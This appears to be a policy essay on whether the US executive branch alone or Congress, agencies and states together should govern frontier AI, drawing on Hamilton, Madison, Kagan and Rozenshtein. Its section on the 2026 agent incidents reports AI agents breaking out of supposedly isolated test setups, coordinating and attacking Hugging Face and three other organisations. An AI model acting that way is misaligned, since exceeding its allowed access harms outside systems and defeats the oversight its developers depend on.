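# Who should govern frontier AI: the executive branch alone, or Congress, several agencies and the states as well

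## Who holds authority over frontier AI in the United States

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. The United States has no general statute on how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must build, test or release one. In 2026 the President and the officials under him took on most of the work of governing these models, partly by instructing federal agencies and partly by making agreements with the companies. This comes close to executive control, in which the President and officials he can direct make and apply the rules, with little part for Congress, courts or states. The alternative is divided oversight, in which Congress, courts, several agencies or the states each hold some independent power over the same decisions. The question is which of the two suits frontier AI better, and for which decisions.

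The question of who holds authority over frontier AI became urgent because the technology and the government's stance both changed quickly. Two years ago, people knew AI mainly for looking things up and making images. Frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The Trump administration at first placed few restrictions on developers, but by June 2026 it had issued two directives that Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". Congress did not make a similar turn. When Trump received AI executives at the White House on September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, Roll Call reported in *Congress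 continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### Six tasks and who performs them

Governing frontier AI involves at least six tasks: setting standards, testing models, delaying or stopping a release, receiving incident reports, punishing violations, and buying systems for government use. One body could do all six, but in practice they are divided among several. Most of the federal bodies, however, answer to the President.

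Federal agencies and developers both set standards for frontier AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance. Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers write much of the rest themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories of a voluntary White House accord promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

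Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for testing for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA also has a key role in this testing. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The White House finished the testing framework that month but had still not published it by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). NIST had earlier signed its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore have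 little way of knowing which models the government has examined or what it found.

The written rules on delaying or stopping a release differ from the practice. Section 3(c) of the June order bars reading its frontier-model provisions as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Yet the Congressional Research Service recorded that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, describing a Senate bill that would require approval before every release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. That is a journalist's interpretation, and the recorded suspension is firmer evidence. But even one compulsory suspension means that the White House exercises a power the June order does not give it.

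No general federal statute requires developers to report AI incidents, though mandatory reporting is among the leading proposals in Congress. Developers do share some findings with the government. On December 2 the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies and the companies assessed the discoveries together and saw no immediate, widespread threat, but they did not identify the affected systems. Secrecy may well have been sensible, since naming a weak cipher invites attacks on it, but it also left the public to trust an assessment by the companies and the executive branch.

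The Justice Department and the states punish lawbreaking that involves AI. Federal prosecutors rely on general criminal laws against computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud. These laws apply to a person who uses AI to break into a network, but they do not require a developer to test its model first. The department announced an AI task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's prosecutors and divisions should notify the task force before they open AI investigations or seek charges, if it asks them to. (The task force's name follows Trump's September order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) State attorneys general enforce state law, and the President cannot direct them.

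The Pentagon is the largest national security buyer of AI. A presidential memorandum of June 5 aimed to speed up military and intelligence use of AI while protecting the systems from foreign theft, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Rocco's summary in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* says it directed the department to revise its procurement so that it could bring in models from several vendors faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts have pressed it to publish as much as it did before. Purchasing is a form of governance because a large customer can set terms that no regulator has imposed. Congress also has some control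 over purchasing, since agencies can spend only what it appropriates. The Congressional Research Service noted that the June order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the vulnerability clearinghouse it was supposed to form.

### Three meanings of "centralised"

People who call this arrangement centralised, or who want more centralisation, can mean three different things.

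Federal authority over AI can mean that Washington prevails over the states. Trump pursued this in December 2025 with an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), and again in March 2026 with a framework that asked Congress to displace those laws and create no new regulator. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) attacked that combination as a power grab on the industry's behalf.

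Governance by "the executive branch alone" can mean that the executive prevails over Congress and the courts. Critics object that officials then act without a statute written for the purpose and with little prospect of review by a judge, while supporters see this as an advantage. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in such documents, the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that objects to its treatment must sue under some other law.

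The White House can prevail over its own agencies. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA's director designates covered frontier models, so the agency's technical authority over a model evidently did not guarantee its freedom to use one.

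An argument for one way of centralizing authority over frontier AI is not an argument for the others. If developers cannot comply with fifty different sets of state rules, that supports a single national rule, but Congress could write that rule and give it to a body that the President does not control. Power would then move from the states to Washington and also away from the White House. The argument that somebody must be able to halt a dangerous model within hours supports giving an official an emergency power, but it has no bearing on whether a state may require developers to publish their safety plans. The need to keep the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department from pursuing conflicting policies is a reason for a strong coordinator, who could still work under a statute and answer to judges. Likewise, distrust of presidents with this much power is not, by itself, a reason to prefer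 fifty state regimes.

### Orders, statutes and preemption

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. Each one has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the authority the President relies on (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). Because the instruction goes to officials, it can bind a private company only where existing law gives those officials power over the company. Otherwise the company can choose whether to comply. The next President can revoke the order with a signature.

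A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that two thirds of each house pass over his veto. It stays in force until Congress changes it, it expires under its own terms or a court strikes it down. A statute therefore takes longer to write and correct than an executive order.

Congress delegates power when it passes a statute authorizing an agency or official to make or apply rules. Presidents often look for an old delegation to support a new policy, and opponents then argue that Congress never meant the statute to cover it.

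An independent agency is a federal body whose heads Congress has tried to protect from dismissal by the President without cause. The courts decide whether that protection is valid. One example is the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive business practices. President Biden's main AI order left independent regulatory agencies out of its definition of "agency" and only "encouraged" them to consider rules of their own.

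Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt all state law on a subject or only part of it. Floor preemption displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. For example, if a federal statute gave developers three days to report an accident, it would displace a state rule allowing ten days but not one allowing a single day. Representative Lori Trahan's revised frontier AI bill would displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

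### Executive Order 14110

How quickly an executive order can disappear is clear from the one that Biden signed on October 30, 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its strongest provision, section 4.2, rested on a delegation: the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supply for national defence. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model capable of serious harm to national security, the economy or public health. A company had to report

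- its training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous flaws and capabilities.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report their clusters' location and power. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. In the same order, Biden told NIST to write guidelines for red-team testing and the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical dangers.

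In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning the reporting duty into a regulation in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen, explains that the rule would have made the reports quarterly. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that earlier industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act had covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas this one would have run indefinitely. The department had not finalized the rule when the presidency changed hands.

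On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Order 14110, which had lasted less than fifteen months, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By the White House's count, the document rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total. The instruction to collect reports on training, weights, red-team results and clusters lapsed, and the pending regulation no longer had an order to carry out. The Defense Production Act did not change. Some of what agencies had already done under the order remained in place that day, but three days later Trump told his advisers to review all of it immediately, in a follow-up order reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Congress did not vote on any of this and was notified eight weeks after the fact by a letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28*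 (2025).

MacCleery calls Biden's policy "written in sand" and argues that it also used up time and political capital that might have gone into a statute, and gave Congress an excuse to do nothing. The first criticism is hard to dispute, but the second is a guess about what a gridlocked Congress would otherwise have done, and she offers little to support it. Some orders do last. Biden's order took its definition of the intelligence community from a 1981 order, and it relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015 and that had outlasted Trump's first term. But an order lasts only as long as successive presidents want it, so it is a weak way to protect a rule on which the parties disagree. The Congressional Research Service found tasks similar to some of those in Biden's order in Trump's order of June 2026, more than sixteen months after the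 revocation, though by then the government was asking developers for access where Biden had demanded reports.

### The position in early December 2026

The United States still has no general federal statute on frontier AI, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Besides the internal standards due in January, the accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027, CNA reported. State AI laws, some already in force, still bind companies regardless of what they have promised the federal government. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, warned clients to check that their voluntary commitments matched both their duties under state law and what they were telling Congress and state attorneys general.

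The elections of November 3 changed who will hold the other offices. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, and will take over both chambers in January 2027. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. That category covers voters angry about electricity bills as well as those afraid of losing control of AI.

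Control of both chambers lets the new Democratic majority hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President. Passing legislation is harder. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that Democrats had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should preempt state law. They also disagree about who should write it, since some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel that would cut into their jurisdictions. Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoes a bill and every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

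## The case in theory for executive control

Supporters of executive control make five main arguments: a president can act quickly, Congress cannot keep up with a crisis, the executive has the secret information and the specialists, voters know whom to blame, and competition with China requires a single national policy. The arguments about speed and coordination are the strongest, but they only justify giving an official power to act in an emergency, not letting the President make all the rules.

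### Speed and unity

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic argument for speed in *The Federalist 70*. He wrote the essay in March 1788 for New Yorkers who were deciding whether to support the new Constitution, some of whom feared a strong president. Hamilton replied that a feeble executive governs badly, whatever its merits in theory. He argued that an executive needs "energy", which comes from unity, duration in office, adequate support and sufficient powers. Unity matters because one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group, and these qualities diminish as the group grows.

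The same argument applies to a dangerous AI model. Suppose that criminals are using a newly released model to break into hospitals. The Commerce Department wants it offline, the NSA wants another day to study it, and the Treasury worries about the banks that depend on it. If all three must agree, the model stays up while they argue. An official who can issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model before the usual procedure is complete can settle the matter within an hour.

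Hamilton, however, was arguing against a divided executive, such as Rome's two consuls or a governor who needs a council's consent. He did not want Congress to be quick. In a legislature, he wrote, prompt decision is "oftener an evil than a benefit", because party disputes encourage deliberation and restrain the majority. A president also gets most of his money and legal powers, two of Hamilton's four sources of energy, from Congress. So the essay gives good reason to put one official in charge of emergency orders, but little reason to let the President write standing rules, such as which models need testing and what developers must report. Taking six months over those rules does some harm, but probably much less than taking six days to stop an attack.

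### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them. If speed is the main advantage of executive control, it should have helped in these cases.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on August 26 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

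If the President had held unlimited power to halt models that month, he would still have needed to know about the attack and whose agents were behind it to stop it while it was under way, and OpenAI itself had not yet connected its agents to the attack. Between July 16 and 20, he could have ordered every developer to search its logs, which might have identified the agents a few days sooner. After July 20, he could have ordered OpenAI to shut them down, but the company was already moving to contain them. A quick order might have made more difference in the aftermath. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and an official who thought this too little or too late could have demanded more.

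Anthropic's case involved a longer delay, with at least three months between the earliest test and public disclosure. On July 30 the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

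The White House can move fast once it has identified a concern, as it did with its export controls of June 2026. But somebody has to tell it about incidents like these first, and no general federal statute required the developers to do so. A duty to report them within a day or two and a rule on how to isolate agents during tests would probably have helped more than a faster White House decision. Both are standing rules that somebody could have written months earlier, without time pressure. An emergency power matters most when officials already know of a danger and the developer refuses to stop. These incidents show that such a power depends on a reporting system, but they don't show that it is useless, since OpenAI did not refuse and Anthropic came forward itself.

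### Whether Congress always comes too late

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Posner and Vermeule make a more ambitious argument than Hamilton's. They compare the American government's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 with its response to the financial crisis of 2008. They borrow from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar period, the idea that legislatures "come too late" to modern crises.

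On this account, nobody knows before a crisis who will gain or lose from a law to prepare for it. That uncertainty might make the law fair, but it also gives legislators little reason to push for it. Once the crisis begins, Congress has the motivation but is too large and too bound by procedure to manage fast-moving events. So the executive acts first, usually by stretching an old statute. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 law that let them make loans, by structuring what was in effect a purchase as a loan.

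Then the President asks Congress for new powers, and Congress grants most of them, with limits. Posner and Vermeule describe this as the executive asking for three steps forward and getting two. After September 11 the White House wanted authority to "deter and pre-empt terrorism" in general, but Congress authorized force only against those connected with the attacks. Congress also set an expiry date for some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2008 the Treasury asked for about $700 billion to spend without court review, and Congress provided the money in stages, with oversight.

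Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, concludes more broadly that the separation of powers has failed to limit government and that the country needs a dominant executive. A hostile review from the Mises Institute describes them as embracing this situation with enthusiasm. A review in Law & Liberty objected that presidents had sought congressional approval for each of the three major wars since the end of the Cold War, even while claiming they did not need it. This is a fair point against the claim that law no longer matters, although a president may ask for a vote mainly to share the blame.

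Congress's record on frontier AI fits the first half of the dilemma rather well. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, reports dozens, if not hundreds, of congressional hearings on AI since ChatGPT's release in 2022, yet Congress still had not required any checks before a model's release. But the executive was late too. Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement and only much later began asking developers for access to their models. Posner and Vermeule concede that administrators also "come too late", because they must respond to each new crisis with old laws.

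The dates in their own cases also limit what the argument can prove. Congress authorised force one week after September 11 and passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks. In 2008 the House rejected the financial rescue on September 29, and Congress passed a revised version within days. Legislation at that speed would come too late to stop a cyberattack, but Congress could still decide who may stop the next one and under what conditions. In both crises the President ended up with a statute that Congress had bargained over. Frontier-model policy in 2026 has not yet reached that stage, and officials are still improvising.

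Posner and Vermeule make a good argument against having Congress write an emergency law in advance. They point out that Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents after Watergate, when public anger was at its height, but then mostly lost the will to enforce them. The summer's incidents and the November elections may have drawn similar attention to AI, and that attention may also fade. Congress could respond by writing a law that does not depend on its continued interest. For example, an emergency power that expires after two years would end without further action by Congress. Frazier thinks the President has no legal basis for compulsory vetting and that Congress should supply one. Frazier also recommends expiry dates and mandatory reviews, but on the grounds that any fixed procedure will soon be testing for outdated dangers.

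### Secrets and specialists

An official who judges whether a model is too dangerous to release may need to know which American systems have unrepaired flaws and what foreign intelligence services can already do. Publishing this information would help attackers. Posner and Vermeule suggest that presidents sometimes ask for sweeping powers partly because they know things about a crisis that they cannot fully share with Congress. The need for secret information is the best reason for involving the NSA in decisions about cyber capabilities.

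Secrecy is a reason to keep the group small, though, and a small group can include people the President does not control. The House and Senate intelligence committees already handle classified material. By Hamilton's reasoning, each extra person makes a secret a little harder to keep, so briefing a few dozen cleared legislators and staff carries some risk. But thousands of executive officials hold clearances too. The need for secrecy rules out an open hearing on a model's most dangerous abilities, but it is as compatible with a cleared committee as with sole control by the President.

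Technical staff are a weaker argument for executive control, because the executive has too few of them. Frazier says the government's main civilian testing body, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need substantially more money and talent to test models well, since the people who can evaluate them are scarce and expensive. He points to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has invested heavily in tests and found that an unsophisticated attacker could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks. He also cites a 2025 report in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had made "minimal progress" in reducing its cyber vulnerabilities.

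Expertise depends on funding, which Congress controls, rather than on the office of President. An independent agency could hire the same experts as an agency under the President if it had the same budget and clearances. There is still a practical case for doing the most sensitive tests in one well-funded place close to the intelligence agencies, whoever that place answers to.

### One person to blame

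Hamilton thought a single executive was safer as well as quicker, because the public can watch one person more easily than several. When a council shares a decision, its members blame one another. He imagined the excuse "I was overruled by my council", and cited New York, where the governor and a council shared the power to appoint officials and blamed each other for scandalous choices.

Elena Kagan, in *Presidential Administration* (2001), built a modern theory on this idea. Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, had worked on domestic policy in the Clinton White House. Clinton regularly sent agencies formal directives and announced the resulting regulations as his own. Kagan argued that this made government more accountable, because voters could see who was responsible for what agencies did and the agencies had to answer to someone elected by the whole country. Congressional committees answer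 to only a few districts, and career officials aren't elected at all. She added that a president can make agencies with overlapping duties follow consistent priorities, and can push them to act when Congress is deadlocked. The argument about deadlock will be stronger once Trump faces a Democratic Congress in January.

Kagan argued that presidential control makes government accountable only to the extent that people can see it. She criticised Reagan's White House for hiding its influence over agencies, because hidden influence leaves more room to favour particular interests. Trump's AI policy partly meets this condition. He announced his Super Intelligence Force on social media in October, so voters can easily tell whose policy it is. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not say what powers it would have. The government also tests models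 largely in secret, so voters can blame Trump for AI policy in general but have little way to judge his decisions about particular models.

Kagan also assumed that there was a statute. In her theory, the President directs how officials use the discretion Congress has given them, and he has no more right than they do to exceed it. Courts should review the result, and Congress may put an agency beyond his direction. She acknowledged that courts had struck down some of Clinton's most prominent initiatives, including his tobacco regulation, for going further than the law allowed. She asked how much weight a president should have among several competing overseers, and she expected the others to remain. Her article therefore supports presidential leadership of an AI agency that Congress has created, but offers much less support for governing frontier AI without a statute.

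Elections are also an imprecise way to hold a president accountable. Kagan accepted that one regulatory decision rarely changes how people vote for president, but argued that even a second-term president cares about his achievements, his legacy and his successor. This is plausible, but those concerns constrain a president less than having to face the voters again. In November 2026, voters who disliked Trump's approach to AI could vote only against other members of his party.

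It is also unclear how much of the government a president actually controls. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith interviewed Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who argues that the obstacle to control is managerial as much as legal. About three million civilians work for the executive branch, and no president can supervise more than a small fraction of their decisions. Rozenshtein expects AI to change this. Officials might have to clear their decisions with a system trained on the President's speeches and corrected by his feedback, which would apply his preferences to choices that never reach him. Goldsmith doubted that such a system could reliably predict a president's wishes within three to five years, and thought a smaller gain in control was more plausible. If Rozenshtein is even partly right, the President will deserve more of the blame that Hamilton and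 Kagan wanted him to bear, but the same tools would also make any abuse of his power more effective.

### One policy for a contest with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument from rivalry in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and compared it to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In his view, no start-up could keep the technology safe from Chinese spies, and no company's chief executive should command something of such military importance. If a lead of a few months could decide the contest, theft or a long dispute over policy might cause the United States to lose.

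The government signed an accord with the leading AI companies in September 2026 but has not taken over AI development. Officials now cite the rivalry mainly as a reason to move fast. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International. He argued that falling behind would increase the danger from known and unknown adversaries.

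Even someone who fully accepts this could still prefer a statute. Congress can also set a single national policy, and a statute can outlast a change of president, which is an advantage in a long contest. Clayton's own comparison does not favour the White House acting alone, because financial firms developed the risk models he cited in cooperation with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, both of which Congress designed to have some independence from the President. He also said that the force would explore what steps Congress might take. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger on theft, because protecting a model's weights from foreign spies requires close work with intelligence agencies, which the executive has to do under any arrangement.

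### What centralising costs

These arguments all concern the benefits of putting authority in one place. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, also set out the drawbacks. They were writing about international bodies, which states can refuse to join, so only some of their criteria apply to a national government.

| Criterion | Example from international bodies | Does it apply to executive control in Washington? |
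|---|---|---|
| Political power | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization | Yes. Agencies and companies pay attention to a strong central office |
| Efficiency | Overlapping environmental treaties duplicated staff and reporting | Yes. Evaluators are scarce, and rival agencies would compete for them |
| Participation | Poorer states and campaign groups struggled to attend many separate forums | Partly. One forum is cheaper to attend, but only if it admits outsiders |
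| Slowness | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 | Mostly no. A president can set up an office in a day, and Congress is the slow body |
| Brittleness | Critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic | Yes. Companies need to win over only one office |
| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Yes, while commitments remain voluntary |

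Efficiency and political power favour the White House, and are good reasons for a single testing centre and a coordinator with enough authority to settle disputes between agencies. Cihon and colleagues count slowness against centralisation, but speed is an advantage of White House control, because a president does not need to negotiate a treaty to coordinate executive departments.

Control by a single office is brittle. If that office misjudges a model, or comes to see the industry's interests as its own, nobody else may have the authority to correct it. Cihon and colleagues worried that a badly designed central body would become permanent, which they called "a fate worse than fragmentation". An executive order is easier to undo, but a mistaken one can still do harm for several years before a new president revokes it.

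Supporters of the present arrangement should worry most about the trade-off between breadth and depth. An international body can usually have many members or strict rules, but not both, because states that dislike the rules stay out. A government with a statute avoids this problem, since the law binds companies whether or not they agree. The White House has recreated the problem by relying on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the September accord with Trump, but they can decline if he asks for more than they want to give, and developers that didn't sign have made no commitments under it.

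## The case in theory for dividing authority

James Madison made the classic argument for dividing power in the same series of essays in which Hamilton defended a strong president. In *Federalist, no. 47* (January 1788), Madison called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held it and whether or not they were elected.

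James Madison took his reasons for dividing authority from the French philosopher Montesquieu. Someone who both makes and enforces the law can write harsh laws to enforce them harshly. A judge who also makes the law can decide a case however he likes, and one who also enforces it "might behave with all the violence of an oppressor". If one office defined a dangerous AI model, decided whether a company's model fit the definition, and heard the company's appeal, it could adjust the definition to catch a company it disliked, and the company would have no one else to appeal to.

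Madison accepted some mixing of powers among the branches and objected only when whoever held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another. The British king could veto laws and appoint judges but could not make a law alone or decide a case, and the state constitutions Madison examined all mixed the powers somewhere. By Madison's standard, Congress could let an agency write testing rules, apply them and fine violators, as long as a court could review the result. The 2026 arrangement is also not what Madison called tyranny, since companies can still sue and Congress can still legislate. The NSA's role in defining a covered frontier model comes closest to what worried him, because the agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models pass it, although the testing that follows is voluntary.

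Madison also opposed giving Congress all the powers of government. In *Federalist 48*, he quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, who had seen them all go to the state's legislature and thought this despotic.

Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (February 1788) that written limits on each branch would not be enough. He saw elections as the main control on government, but thought it also needed "auxiliary precautions". Officials in each branch had to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For frontier AI, the means would include subpoenas and access to classified test results. The motive is harder to supply. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that members of Congress act more as partisans than as defenders of Congress. From January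 2027, a Democratic majority will have a strong partisan reason to investigate Trump's AI policy, but that reason will disappear whenever one party holds both Congress and the presidency.

Madison also counted the states as a check. He wrote that Americans divide power between two levels of government and then divide it again within each, which gives their rights a "double security". However, he thought a faction could take over a small republic more easily than a large one, and gave Rhode Island as his example. His reasoning therefore supports keeping the states as a check on Washington, but it is not a reason to trust any particular state's AI law.

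### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Madison could assume that a president had to work through other people. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI is removing this and other practical limits on the office. He describes five mechanisms and says none of them needs AI much more advanced than today's. Four would expand what a president can do, and the fifth would tighten his control over the officials who act for him.

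Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers, which come from the Constitution and statutes. Courts usually defer to a president who invokes them, so in his view the real limit was that emergencies ended. He imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid. Within hours the President orders the monitoring of all network traffic and the screening of financial transactions. The crisis passes in two days, but the monitoring continues. His argument assumes that AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the threat never recedes. He offers little evidence for this, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. His history is also oversimplified. He counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect, so emergencies had stopped ending before AI came along. A law that made emergencies expire would therefore be worth having even if he is wrong about AI.

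He next points out that governments have never had enough staff to enforce every law, so prosecutors choose their cases, and Congress sets harsh penalties expecting them to ignore minor offences. If AI detected every violation, a president could order officials to pursue them all, including every foreigner who overstays a visa. The president could even claim that his constitutional duty to execute the laws required it. He assumes that a shortage of staff is what limits enforcement. This is plausible for detection, but a government that detects a million violations still needs judges and hearings to deal with them. Uniform enforcement would also hit the president's own voters.

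Selective enforcement seems a more likely abuse. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) describes a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find thousands of undetected crimes. A malicious government could use it to pursue opponents and ignore allies, and defendants rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

Rozenshtein's argument about information starts from the rule that the First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech. AI makes it easy to send every citizen a different message. He imagines a scandal in 2027 in which the White House uses an AI system to tell a worried parent that a congressional investigation threatens police funding, and to tell a law student that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. Platforms, under pressure, bury news of the hearings. He assumes that enough tailored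 messages can drown out everybody else. This is probably the least convincing of the five mechanisms, because the opposition, the press and state governments can use similar models. The law is also less permissive than he suggests, because pressing a platform to hide other people's speech is not government speech, and the First Amendment forbids it when the pressure amounts to coercion. The scenario becomes much more worrying if the President has a model that nobody else can use.

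Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for national security AI that even its designers cannot fully explain and that operates inside a system of official secrecy. In his example, a foreign military's AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 one morning. An American system detects it in 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. A Cyber Command officer hears about it at 3:51, the President is told at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out when CNN reports it.

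The argument depends on officials authorising such attacks in advance. If they do, Congress loses its chance to intervene, but on this account so does the President. Power passes to whoever wrote the instructions, which is dangerous but is not the concentration of presidential power that the lecture was meant to explain. Someone also has to write those instructions beforehand, at human speed, when a congressional committee could still read them.

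The last mechanism is direct control of the bureaucracy. Under the theory of the unitary executive, all executive authority belongs to the President, so he must be able to control everyone who uses it. In practice, Rozenshtein says, even the most diligent presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. He and Goldsmith discussed an AI model of a president's preferences, which could also supply an "opinion" on smaller matters such as wetland permits and organic labels. Monitoring has already begun on a small scale. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, used a Meta model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. DiNapoli (2026) adds in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that a model centred on the Oval Office could change presidential record-keeping.

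This mechanism matters most because it would strengthen the other four. An emergency order, for example, could take effect in every agency at once. The mechanism rests on the plausible premise that officials' ignorance and independence limit a president more than the law does. Its weak point is that wherever the model predicted a president's wishes wrongly, the aides who trained and corrected it would be making the decisions. Some voters would welcome the change, since they elected the president, not the officials who slow him down. Rozenshtein replies that this friction may be part of what protects the country from tyranny.

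He is less sure of his remedies than of his diagnosis, and admits problems with nearly all of them.

| Remedy | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Congress must authorise highly capable AI systems before the executive uses them | The President can veto the bill, or interpret it narrowly |
| Emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed | The President can veto this too |
| A person must approve critical decisions | Approval may become a rubber stamp |
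| An independent inspector general with technical staff oversees the government's AI | The inspector may come to side with the agencies |
| Congress and the courts get their own AI experts | They may understand the technology and still defer to the President |
| Companies that sell AI to the government must accept audits and explain their systems | Secrecy rules may exempt the most sensitive systems |
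| Developers build AI systems that follow the law | Nobody has settled how to train a model to do so |
| Courts hold that Congress may regulate the executive's AI | The Supreme Court increasingly favours the unitary executive |

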